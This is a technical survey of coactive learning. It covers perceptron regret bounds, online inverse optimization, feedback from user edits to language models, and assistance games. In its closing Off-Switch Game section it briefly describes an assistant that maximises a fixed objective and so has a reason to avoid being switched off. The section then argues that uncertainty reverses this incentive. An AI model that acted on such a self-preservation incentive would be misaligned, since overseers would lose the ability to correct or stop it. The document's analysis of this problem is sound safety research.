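The idea is that every improvement moves the learned weights in the direction of the true ones, but the learned weights can't grow quickly. In round t, the weights change by d_t = φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t).

1. Bound the length of the learned weights. Expanding the square gives ‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² + 2w_t · d_t + ‖d_t‖². The middle term can't be positive, because y_t had the highest score under w_t and so ȳ_t scored no higher. The last term is at most (2R)², because each feature list has length at most R. Adding up T rounds gives ‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R√T.
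2. Measure progress towards the true weights. Since utility is linear, w* · d_t is exactly the utility the user gained in round t. The learned weights are the sum of all the changes, so w* · w_{T+1} equals the user's total gain.
3. Combine the two. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w* · w_{T+1} can't exceed ‖w*‖ times ‖w_{T+1}‖. The total gain is therefore at most 2R‖w*‖√T.
4. Convert gain into regret. By the definition of α-informative feedback, the total gain is at least α times the total regret, minus the total error. Rearranging and dividing by αT gives the result.

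If feedback is only α-informative in expectation, the same argument bounds the expected regret.

For the email example, R is √2, ‖w*‖ is 1 and the lowest α is 0.25. With no errors, the bound on total regret after three rounds is 19.6, seven times the actual 2.8. A factor of 2 comes from treating every reply as if it were as weak as the one in round 2. The other factor, about 3.5, comes from the first step, where the limit on the weights' length is 4.9 but they only reached 1.4. The bound is also uninformative at first, because the bound on average regret doesn't fall below 1.4, the regret from showing A every time, until round 66.

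Neither the perceptron's choices nor its updates depend on α. We use it only afterwards, to describe the replies. The bound holds for every value of α, provided we calculate the errors using that value. If we set α to 1 in the email example, the first two replies fall short by 0.8 and 0.6, and the bound becomes 1.4 + 4.9 = 6.3. This is much tighter than 19.6, although most of the replies now count as errors.

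### Why no algorithm can do better in general

Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no coactive algorithm can guarantee a faster rate than 1/√T in general, even if the user always returns the best option. They construct a problem in which each request has two options, +1 and −1, and depends on a feature that no other request uses, so nothing the system learns in one round helps in the next.

For any sequence of choices the algorithm makes, there is a user who would have preferred the opposite every time. This user's weights each have magnitude 1/√T, so the weight vector has norm 1. Each choice adds 2/√T to the total regret, so the average regret is also 2/√T. This equals the perceptron's upper bound, since R, ‖w*‖ and α are all 1.

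The construction needs as many features as rounds, which would mean a person with a new consideration for every email. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) proves that if the number of features is fixed and the user always returns the best option, total regret can stay below a limit that doesn't depend on T.

### Batches and other measures of loss

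A busy service may not be able to update its weights after every reply. If it updates every k rounds, the second term of the bound grows by a factor of √k. Updating every 25 rounds makes that term five times as large, so the service needs 25 times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

Regret as defined so far is proportional to the utility gap, but a designer may want a measure that, for example, ignores gaps below 0.1. The convex preference perceptron handles any loss that is a convex function of the gap and never rises faster than some fixed rate. Its step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and it keeps the weights within a bounded set. The loss approaches its minimum at the same 1/√T rate, with larger constants. In the linear bound, ξ_t can be negative, so a reply that gains more than α requires can offset one that falls short, but the bound for convex losses counts only the shortfalls.

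For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, Shivaswamy and Joachims obtain a faster rate of log(T)/T. Their algorithm records the directions in which it has changed the weights and takes smaller steps along them. The bound is proportional to the number of features, N, and keeping the weights within their allowed range takes time proportional to N³.

The faster rate doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the two apply to different quantities. For example, if the loss is the squared utility gap, a gap of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. An average squared gap of log(T)/T guarantees only that the average gap is at most √(log(T)/T), which is slightly worse than 1/√T.

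Another variant multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. Its bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which helps when a system measures thousands of features and the user cares about a few. It requires the true weights to be non-negative, so the email assistant would need to measure informality instead of formality.

### Extending the guarantee to non-linear models

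All these results assume that utility is linear in known features, which doesn't suit language models. In 2024, Tucker and colleagues showed that the linear model isn't essential. Their theorem applies to any method that learns a scoring function h from pairs, including a neural network.

They define a loss for each pair. If h puts the worse option first or the two tie, the loss is the utility difference between them. If h puts the better option first, the loss is minus that difference. Suppose the system always presents the option with the highest score. The user's reply can't score higher than the proposal, so whenever the reply is an improvement, h has ranked the pair wrongly or tied it. The loss then equals the user's gain, and combining this with the definition of α-informative feedback gives

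average regret ≤ (Σ ξ_t)/(αT) + L_T/(αT),

where L_T is the total loss over T rounds. If L_T grows more slowly than T and there are no errors, average regret goes to zero. For the perceptron, L_T is at most 2R‖w*‖√T, which gives the original bound.

Nobody has proved that L_T grows slowly enough for language models, and Tucker and colleagues don't expect a similar formula for deep networks. High accuracy on ordinary test pairs wouldn't show that L_T grows slowly enough either, because the pairs that matter are the ones the current model gets wrong.

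The theorem also requires the system to find the highest-scoring response, which is impossible when any text is an option. CoRLL, the algorithm that Tucker and colleagues tested with simulated users, instead samples a few responses and presents the one with the highest score. The user may then return a response that the model already scores higher than the one presented. Tucker and colleagues note that such feedback does little to improve the model. The user has still received a worse draft than the model could have written, and the total loss L_T doesn't measure that shortfall.

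Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, prove more for language models by assuming more about the user. They try to minimise the amount of editing while keeping the model close to its original version. Let π*(y) be the probability that the ideal model, by this standard, gives response y. They assume that for any two responses,

(chance of editing y into y′) / (chance of editing y′ into y) = π*(y′)/π*(y).

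They also assume that editing any response has at least some minimum chance, γ, of producing the best one. Under these assumptions, the preferences implied by edits follow the Bradley–Terry model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, can get as close to the ideal model as desired, given enough data that covers the relevant responses. Training the model to imitate the edited texts has a weaker guarantee, because it leaves an error that more data doesn't remove. This error is larger when γ is small and the original model is far from ideal.

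These assumptions don't fit a careful editor. Since every response has some chance of being edited into the best one, the equation implies that the user sometimes edits the best response into each of the others the ideal model could produce. Minimising editing is also different from maximising utility, because someone who gives up on a bad draft makes no edits.

Other kinds of correction can fit the same framework. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) consider robots that learn from steering corrections, comparisons or instructions such as "avoid doors". They convert each correction into a loss for every available action and assume that the action with the lowest loss closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best one. Under some further conditions, total regret then grows no faster than √T/α. But when they apply this general argument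 to the preference perceptron, the bound grows in proportion to T, which guarantees nothing, so they have to use the perceptron's original proof to recover √T.

### Letting the user explore

A dueling bandit algorithm must find good options by trying them, which takes many trials when there are many options. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) gives a worst-case lower bound on total regret that grows in proportion to √(AT), where A is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. Going from 100 options to a million multiplies this bound by 100. For options described by d features, *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) proves a lower bound of d√T/(24√2).

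The perceptron's bound contains neither A nor d, because the user does much of the searching. Tucker and colleagues therefore argue that coactive learning can be much faster than dueling bandits for language models, which have an enormous number of possible responses.

However, the comparison somewhat favors coactive learning. The number of features can still matter indirectly, since R and ‖w*‖ may both grow in proportion to √d if each extra feature matters to the user. The bounds also treat noise differently. In the proof with d features, the utility gaps shrink as T grows, so the person's choices become close to coin flips. A coactive user would probably make mistakes with such small gaps too, but the perceptron's bound counts those mistakes separately.

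User-led exploration also depends on what the user thinks of. Suppose the assistant shows C and the user always accepts it because they never think of D. The gain is zero, so the error is 0.6α in each round. The bound on average regret divides this error by α, which adds 0.6 to the bound however long the interaction lasts. A dueling bandit algorithm would eventually show D.

### Mistaken edits and changing tastes

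Some of the clicks in the Google study implied a worse ranking, and the perceptron can be very sensitive to mistakes like these. Suppose it has weights of (1, −1) and shows D, and the user accidentally returns A. The update adds (−1, 1), which resets both weights to zero. This would happen even if the user had kept D in a thousand earlier rounds, because the perceptron doesn't change its weights when the user accepts a proposal.

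*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) reports that the earlier coactive algorithms can be unstable and ineffective in real settings, where feedback is often noisy and biased. Clicks are biased, for example, when people choose a result because it is near the top. The paper addresses this by perturbing what users see.

The proof also assumes that the user's weights never change, since it measures every gain with the same w*. The theorem doesn't cover a change in these weights, but the perceptron can still adapt to one. Suppose the user starts to like formality, so that its weight becomes +0.6 and C becomes the favourite. The assistant shows D, and the user returns C. This brings the learned weights to (1, 0), which leaves C and D tied. If the assistant shows D again, a second correction brings the learned weights to (1, 1), and from then on it shows C. The perceptron adapts quickly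 because it doesn't accumulate evidence from the proposals that the user accepts, but this also makes it vulnerable to mistakes.

### When the system lacks a feature

If the assistant measures only brevity, it learns nothing from the edit from A to B. Both drafts are long, so their measured features are identical and the weights don't change, no matter how often the person makes the same correction.

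*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) lets users supply missing features. In the paper's example, someone planning a trip to New York replaces Central Park with the Museum of Modern Art and explains that they prefer indoor activities in winter. The system adds "indoor activity in winter" as a new feature with a starting weight of zero, then learns its weight from this and later corrections. This helps both when the designer has left out a feature and when users only discover what they care about as they look at the options.

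Asking for an explanation every time would be tiresome, so the algorithm asks only when no set of weights on the current features would rank every reply above the proposal it replaced. The edit from A to B meets this condition immediately, since both drafts are long and no weight on brevity can rank B above A. If the person says that B is less formal, the assistant adds formality to its features and can continue as in the original example.

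The regret bound has an extra term, (Σ η_t)/(αT), where η_t is the part of the user's gain in round t that comes from features the system still lacks. Average regret may therefore never reach zero if important features remain missing.

In a simulation with 50 relevant features, Teso and colleagues started their algorithm with two. It reached zero median loss after 41 rounds, having acquired about 30 features. Ordinary coactive learning took 11 rounds when it had all 50 features from the start, but never reached zero median loss when it had 80% of them or fewer. The rule for requesting explanations is less reliable when users make mistakes, because a contradictory pair of replies can look like a missing feature. The system could then ask for an explanation in every round, though this didn't happen in their tests.

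### When nobody can find the best option

The perceptron's proof assumes that the system presents the option with the highest estimated utility. For many planning problems, finding that option takes far too long. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, use the example of finding a route through many cities when the system doesn't know how the expert weighs the features of each road. The system offers a route that, under its current weights, no single small change would improve. The expert then makes a series of small changes, each improving the route by at least κ, and stops when no such change remains. The number of changes is the expert's effort, C_t.

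This is enough for the proof to hold. The first change can't raise the score the system gives the route, because the route was locally optimal. The system can therefore learn from the last route in the expert's series that scores no higher than its own proposal, which keeps the middle term in the first step of the proof zero or negative, as required.

If the system learns from the expert's final route, the expert's gain is at least κC_t, and the rest of the argument gives an average effort of at most 2R‖w*‖/(κ√T). Goetschalckx and colleagues also analyse a cost-sensitive perceptron, which multiplies each update by C_t. They prove that

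Σ C_t² ≤ 4R²‖w*‖²/κ²,

so the expert's total effort stays below a constant, no matter how many problems arrive.

The ordinary perceptron has the same limit on total effort, although the published bound for it is weaker. Let M be the number of rounds in which the expert changes something. Only those rounds alter the weights, so κ Σ C_t ≤ 2R‖w*‖√M. Each of them takes at least one change, so M is at most Σ C_t, and substituting this gives Σ C_t ≤ 4R²‖w*‖²/κ². In the published experiments, the cost-sensitive version did best on most of the noisy problems but worst on the noise-free problem of planning routes for several salespeople, possibly because a few large early corrections dominated its weights.

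These bounds limit how much work the expert does, which is different from regret. A route may still be much longer than the best one even if no single change improves it by κ.

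## Theory: how little total error a learner can make

The perceptron's bound on total regret grows in proportion to √T. But if the number of features is fixed and the user always returns the best option, total regret can stay below a limit however large T gets.

Researchers have studied this question mainly in a problem called online inverse linear optimization, or contextual recommendation. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a map service. The service has each route's travel time, traffic, distance and number of turns, but not the weights the driver puts on them. It recommends a route and then sees which one the driver took. The driver always takes the best route according to a fixed linear utility function. The service never finds out how much worse its recommendation was.

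This is coactive learning with the best possible feedback. The driver's choice closes the whole gap between the recommendation and the best route, so α is 1 and the feedback has no errors. Suppose that the feature lists and the true weights all have Euclidean length at most 1. The perceptron's bound on total regret is then 2√T, regardless of the number of features, d.

### From √T to d log T

Andreas Bärmann, Sebastian Pokutta and Oskar Schneider introduced the online version of the problem in 2017. They also obtained a bound of order √T, using methods that, like the perceptron, adjust the weights a little after each choice. These methods don't use all the information in a choice. If a driver picks one route out of 50, we can rule out all the weights that would have made another route better. In 2021, Omar Besbes, Yuri Fonseca and Ilan Lobel kept track of the region of weights that were still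 possible and guessed its centre, which gave a bound of order d⁴ log T.

Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this to d log T with an argument about volume:

1. Guess the weights at the region's centre of gravity, and recommend the best option under that guess.
2. If the user chooses something else, the guess undervalued that choice relative to the recommendation. This rules out everything on one side of a plane through the guess. Any such cut removes at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%.
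3. Allow for thin regions. A long, thin sliver has almost no volume, but a request whose options differ along its length can still lead to a costly mistake. The algorithm therefore pads the region by 1/T on every side and uses the centre of gravity of the padded region.
4. Count the costly mistakes. Whenever the region is wide enough to allow one, the padded volume falls by at least 10%. It starts at (T + 1)^d times its minimum, so this can happen at most about 9.5 d ln(T + 1) times. The remaining mistakes cost at most about d/T each, up to a constant, so together they add only a term of order d.

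Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies √T by 32 but only doubles log T. Gollapudi and colleagues also found a bound that doesn't depend on T, but it is of order d^(2d+2), which is 10²² for ten features.

Finding the centre takes longer as the choices accumulate, because each one adds constraints to the region. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by summarising past choices in a d × d matrix, which keeps the d log T bound without the time per round growing with T. The slowest step was then keeping the learned weights within a fixed range. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) removes that step, which is unnecessary because doubling all the weights doesn't change which option scores highest.

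### A total that stops growing

*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) proved the first bound of order d that holds for any sets of options and any number of rounds. The method makes a long list of candidate utility functions at every level of accuracy. Each candidate votes for the options it rates close enough to the best, and the system recommends the option with the most votes. The system then deletes every candidate that didn't vote for the user's actual choice, and doubles the vote of every candidate that voted for that choice but not for the recommendation.

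The total weight of the votes never rises. But at each level of accuracy, the candidate closest to the truth is never eliminated, and its vote doubles in weight whenever the system makes a mistake larger than that level. The system can therefore make only a few large mistakes. It can make more small ones, but their number grows slowly enough as their size shrinks that the total loss stays finite.

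This method is impractical because the number of candidates grows roughly as T^d. It also doesn't produce a single utility function that explains its recommendations. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) solves both problems. Its algorithm chooses one set of weights before it sees the options, and its update takes on the order of d² operations per round. Cogentic, an AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result without human help after the initial prompt. The researchers verified the proof and worked out further applications.

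### The variable-metric algorithm

The algorithm keeps a list of weights, w_t, and a matrix, H_t, which records how much it has learned in each direction. The weights start at zero and H₁ is the identity matrix. After each recommendation that differs from the user's choice, the algorithm does the following:

1. Subtract the recommendation's features from those of the user's choice, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction v_t.
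2. Calculate s_t = √(v_tᵀH_t⁻¹v_t). This is 1 if the direction is entirely new, and it falls towards zero as evidence accumulates.
3. Stretch the matrix along that direction: H_{t+1} = H_t + (τ/s_t)v_tv_tᵀ.
4. Move the weights: w_{t+1} = w_t + λH_{t+1}⁻¹v_t.

The constants are τ = 1/(6d) and λ = 1/(2√3 d). If H_t never changed, the algorithm would be a perceptron with steps of equal length. H_t makes the steps shorter in directions where the algorithm has already learned a lot.

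For example, suppose the email assistant shows A and the user picks D, which is shorter and less formal. With two features, the new weights are about 0.094 for brevity and −0.094 for formality. These are much smaller than the true weights of 0.8 and −0.6, but they already put D first, so the algorithm can stop making mistakes without finding the true weights.

### Why the total is finite

Let w* be the true weights and r_t = (w* − w_t) · v_t. The proof shows that every mistake that adds to the total error also brings the learned weights closer to the true ones, apart from a limited amount of overshooting.

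1. Bound the utility lost in each round. The recommendation scored highest under w_t, so w_t · v_t can't be positive, and r_t is at least w* · v_t. Two feature lists of length at most 1 can differ by at most 2, so the utility lost is at most 2r_t.
2. Measure the distance to the true weights by D_t² = (w_t − w*)ᵀH_t(w_t − w*). Moving the weights lowers this by 2λr_t, apart from an overshoot of at most λ²s_t². Stretching the matrix raises it by (τ/s_t)r_t², which the choice of τ and λ keeps below λr_t. Together, these give D²_{t+1} ≤ D_t² − λr_t + λ²s_t².
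3. Limit the total overshoot. Cai and colleagues use the trace of H_t^(−1/2), which is the sum of its diagonal entries. It starts at d, can't fall below zero, and drops by at least τs_t²/4 in every round. The sum of all the s_t² is therefore at most 4d/τ = 24d², however many rounds there are.
4. Add up the rounds. The squared distance starts at 1 or less, and the overshoot adds at most λ² × 24d² = 2. So λ times the sum of the r_t is at most 3, and the sum is at most 6√3 d, which is less than 11d. Doubling this bounds the total regret by 22d.

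Dividing by s_t in the matrix update removes log T. With one feature, H_t is a single number, h, and s_t² is 1/h. Adding τ/s_t at each step makes h grow roughly as t², so the sum of the s_t² converges. If the algorithm added only τ, h would grow in proportion to t, and the sum would grow like log T. Earlier proofs tracked the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which has no upper limit.

A learner with finite regret can still make infinitely many mistakes if the mistakes shrink fast enough. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves that the number of mistakes is also finite if the features are whole numbers and the best option always wins by at least a fixed margin.

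### The best possible dependence on features

No algorithm can guarantee a total error below √d, where d is the number of features. The proof is essentially the one Shivaswamy and Joachims used for their √T lower bound, but it ends after d rounds. If the user's weights all have size 1/√d and random signs, any algorithm picks the worse option half the time and loses 2/√d whenever it does, so its expected loss over the d rounds is √d.

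Later in September 2026, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) proved that a randomized algorithm can achieve this rate. The algorithm compares the options in pairs at many levels of accuracy, then chooses among them with balanced probabilities. Its expected regret is at most 2²¹√d. The constant is about two million, so this bound is lower than 22d only when there are more than nine billion features. Sakaue did not try to reduce the constant, and the algorithm has no polynomial limit on its running time.

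In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reached the √d rate in polynomial time, with a bound of 13√d and no randomness. It changed one part of the variable-metric algorithm. Cai and colleagues never undo a stretch of the matrix, so each stretch has to be small to keep the distance D_t under control. Gupta and colleagues undo a stretch once the weights have moved far enough along its direction, which lowers the measured distance by enough to offset the step that came before the stretch. Only the stretches still in place at the end count toward the bound, and their s_t² add up to at most 9d instead of 24d². The algorithm can therefore take larger steps, of size 1/(3√d). Another AI system, Colosseum, found the proof, and the researchers verified the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

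| Date | Source | Total regret, up to a constant | Operations per round, apart from finding the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Bärmann and colleagues | √T | d |
| 2021 | Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ log T | Grows with T |
| 2021 | Gollapudi and colleagues | d log T | Grows with T |
| 2025 | Sakaue and colleagues | d log T | d³ |
| March 2026 | Sakaue | d log T | d² |
| August 2026 | Dewasurendra | d | About T^d |
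| September 2026 | Cai and colleagues | d | d² |
| September 2026 | Sakaue | √d | No polynomial limit known |
| October 2026 | Gupta and colleagues | √d | d² log T on average |

The last figure is for a version that skips very small stretches. It is still an open question whether an algorithm can achieve √d without its time per round growing with T.

### When the user doesn't choose the best option

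Most of these results assume that the user never makes a poor choice. In November 2026, Sakaue relaxed this assumption in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*. Let D_T be the total utility that the user gives up by not choosing the best options. Compared with the user's actual choices, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

√d + d^(1/4)√D_T.

The algorithm doesn't need D_T as an input. If the user gives up four times as much utility, the second term only doubles. But when error is measured against the best options, the bound is of order √d + D_T, because an algorithm that only matches the user loses the same utility the user gives up.

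For coactive learning, D_T is a pessimistic measure because it counts every edit that stops short of the best draft, even though such edits still point the learner in the right direction. The proof by Cai and colleagues includes no penalty for these edits. It uses the user's choice only to show that r_t isn't negative, which holds whenever the choice is at least as good as the recommendation. The rest of the proof is unchanged, but the 22d bound now applies to the loss relative to what the user chose, which may be worse than the best option.

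That difference can be large. Gollapudi and colleagues describe a case with one decent option, worth 0.2, and a huge number of others, one of which is worth 0.8. The user returns the decent option unless the system has already shown the best one. Each reply is at least as good as anything the system showed, but doesn't help it find the best option. The expected regret grows exponentially with d, even if the system can show a long list each time.

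### A finite bound for coactive learning

Strictly α-informative feedback rules out this case, because the user must close at least a fraction α of the gap every time. It also lets us turn the bound relative to the user's choices into one relative to the best options:

α × (total regret) ≤ (total gain from the user's replies) ≤ 22d.

So total regret is at most 22d/α. Cai and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their proof and the definition of α-informative feedback. The proof by Gupta and colleagues also requires only that replies be at least as good as the recommendation, so the same step gives a bound of 13√d/α.

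The perceptron's bound under the same conditions is 2√T/α. Since all three bounds are divided by α, the quality of the feedback doesn't affect which one is lowest:

| Features | 22d | Lower than 2√T after round | 13√d | Lower than 2√T after round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 220 | 12,100 | 41 | 423 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 1.21 million | 130 | 4,225 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 121 million | 411 | 42,250 |
| 1 million | 22 million | 121 trillion | 13,000 | 42 million |

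With ten features and ten emails a day, the 22d bound would take more than three years to become better than the perceptron's. Both proofs assume fixed weights, so the user's tastes would have to stay the same all that time. The 13√d bound would become better than the perceptron's in about six weeks. These comparisons are only between bounds, and an algorithm's actual regret can be much lower than its bound, as the perceptron's was in the email example.

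Errors in the replies can matter more than the choice of algorithm. If some replies gain less than α requires but none is worse than the proposal, the derived bound becomes (22d + Σξ_t)/α, which has the same error term as the perceptron's bound. Suppose α is 1 and the replies fall short of the best option by 0.05 on average. By round 12,100, the errors add 605 to each bound, while the rest of each is only 220. Replies that are worse than the proposal add a further term proportional to the total harm. Cai and colleagues need an upper limit on that harm in advance to set the step size, but Gupta and colleagues don't.

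When there are very many features, the perceptron's bound can in practice stay the lowest indefinitely, because d doesn't appear in it. If the feature lists and the true weights get longer as we add features, all three bounds grow by the same factor, so the crossing points stay where they are. The perceptron also needs fewer computing resources. With a million features, it stores a million weights, whereas the variable-metric algorithm also needs a matrix with a trillion entries.

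Regret bounds can be much smaller for some problems with many features. If the differences between the user's choices and the recommendations span only k dimensions, a version of the variable-metric algorithm has a regret bound of 84k, and it doesn't need k as an input. For example, if an assistant measures a thousand features of each email but its drafts differ from the user's choices in only ten independent ways, the bound is 840 instead of 22,000. Sakaue's November algorithm also does better when the true weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If the user also always chooses the best option, its regret is at most a constant times log(d + 1). The logarithm is about 14 for a million features, but the paper doesn't specify the constant.

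## Theory: comparisons and corrections within value learning

The preference perceptron assumes only that an edited draft is better than the original, while most of the map-service algorithms assume that the driver took the best route available. What a choice reveals therefore depends on what else the person could have chosen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) build a general method on this idea in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They interpret comparisons, edits, demonstrations and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of alternatives, so all of them provide evidence about the same hidden utility function.

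### One formula for many kinds of feedback

To interpret an act this way, the system needs a list of the things the person could have done and a rule that turns each of them into an outcome with a utility. The probability that the person picks option c from the set C is then

P(c) = e^(kU(c)) / (the sum of e^(kU(c′)) over every option c′ in C),

where k measures how consistently the person picks better options. If k is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best. With two options and k equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Jeon and colleagues show that the formula makes the fewest further assumptions, in the sense of having maximum entropy, about someone whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average.

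Here is how it applies to the four email drafts, using the weights of the user who dislikes formality and setting k to 1:

| What the person does | Assumed alternatives | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Picks C in a comparison with B | B, C | 55% |
| Improves A into B | A, B | 65% |
| Corrects A into B, when they could have changed either feature | A, B, C | 36% |
| Writes D from scratch, as a demonstration | A, B, C, D | 45% |

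The table describes the edit from A to B as both an improvement and a correction. As an improvement, it shows only that B is better than A. As a correction, it also shows that the person chose to make the email less formal when they could have shortened it, which suggests that formality bothers them more than length. That inference is wrong here, because shortening A would have gained 0.8 and making it casual gained 0.6. Treating the edit as a correction gives us more information, but it requires the person to have considered both changes.

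Other acts need more interpretation. When someone pushes a robot's arm, they change its position at one moment, and the system has to assume how they would like the rest of the movement to change. Jeon and colleagues bend the whole path smoothly to pass through the new position. When someone switches a robot off, they are choosing between the robot stopping where it is and continuing what it was about to do. A clean carpet can also be evidence that people have walked around it for months, from which a robot can infer that it should do the same.

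Because every act has a probability under each possible utility function, the system can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the email user is equally likely to dislike formality (a weight of −0.6) or like it (+0.6). If they pick D over C, the probability that they dislike formality rises to 65%. If they later improve A into B, it rises to 77%.

The system can also choose which kind of feedback to request. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful once the system had a rough idea of the reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that works out which features a person's earlier teaching covered poorly, then uses comparisons to ask about them. This method beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% in simulations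 with few questions. It also recovered people's rewards more accurately in a user study, and more so when the robot explained what to pay attention to.

### When the system assumes the wrong alternatives

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. They never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

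To measure the damage, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava. They gave the robot a mistaken list of the routes the person could have shown, then measured how much reward it lost compared with a robot that had the right list. Some mistakes did no harm on average, because the gains and losses cancel out if the person would choose the same route from either list and the two lists are equally likely to be the right one.

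The worst results came when the robot's list of routes available to the person included the best route, which the person didn't have, and omitted some routes they did have. The person's choice can then be the worst route on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what they want. The average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's routes plus some extra ones. In one case the loss reached 24.7.

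The same thing can happen with emails. Suppose the person only thinks of long drafts, A and B, and chooses B. If the assistant assumes they chose among B, C and D, it infers that they dislike brevity, because B is the only long draft of the three. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a longer list of options. Adding A would let the assistant learn that the person dislikes formality, but it would still wrongly infer that they dislike brevity. Coactive learning avoids the problem by using only the proposal and the reply, both of which the person has certainly seen. It learns about formality from this edit and leaves brevity undecided.

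These experiments show why a method that draws more conclusions from each act isn't always better. They used randomly generated lists in small simulated worlds, so they don't show how often real people overlook alternatives.

### Inferring goals from a sequence of actions

So far each choice has led directly to an outcome, but some choices make sense only because of what comes next. A driver on the way to an airport, for example, may turn away from it for two blocks to reach a motorway. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) handles such cases by looking for a reward function that would make the whole sequence of actions optimal, or nearly so. Many reward functions usually meet this condition. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every route optimal. IRL algorithms therefore need a further rule or prior assumption to choose a reward function.

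*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with using IRL to build a helpful robot. If the robot watches someone make coffee and adopts their reward function, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward instead. The harder problem is that IRL assumes the person is doing the task as well as possible, but someone who knows that a robot is watching might do it differently to teach it.

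They solve this by modeling the person and the robot as players in a cooperative game, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and updates it as the person acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal robot can choose its actions using only the current state and its current beliefs about θ, without remembering the whole history.

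Teaching a task can differ from doing it well, as a small example shows. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Making two staples gives the person 1.02, but the robot would then probably make 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each gives the person only 1.00, but the robot learns that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that assumed the person had made the most valuable pair they could would conclude that the two items were worth exactly the same.

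### When to ask and when to act

In the paperclip game, the robot gets no more information once it starts work, so it does best by acting on its average estimate of θ. Uncertainty changes what a system should do only if the system can still learn something.

Suppose the email assistant is serving one of the two users from before and doesn't know which. C and D both have an average utility of 0.8. If the assistant asks whether the email should be formal and gets a truthful answer, it can send D to the user who dislikes formality, for a utility of 0.8, and C to the one who likes it, for 1.4. This raises the average to 1.1, so the question is worth asking if asking it lowers the user's utility by less than 0.3.

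This calculation can favour a different question from the one that provides the most information. A question about the user's favourite font might remove a lot of uncertainty, but its value is zero if no answer would change which draft the assistant sends.

The assistant can also learn by acting and letting the user correct it. If answering a question lowers the user's utility by 0.1 and replacing a wrong draft lowers it by 0.15, then showing D first, which is wrong half the time, lowers utility by 0.075 on average, less than asking does. This is an argument for coactive learning, but it doesn't apply if the assistant sends the email before the user sees it.

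Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model to make these estimates. The model lists several things the user might mean, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action, and estimates how well the assistant would do afterwards. On a household planning test with simulated users, the method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, when users could correct answers with little effort, the method often found no benefit in asking first.

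### A reason to accept correction

An assistant trying to maximize a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the assistant's uncertainty about what the person wants can reverse this incentive.

For example, suppose an assistant is deciding whether to send an email, and assigns a 70% chance that sending it is worth 1 to the user and a 30% chance that it is worth −2. Sending it immediately has an expected utility of 0.1, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If the assistant waits for approval and the user never makes mistakes, the user will allow the email when it helps and block it when it doesn't, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.7. In general, if U is the action's utility to such a user, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which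 is at least as high as the better of the other two options.

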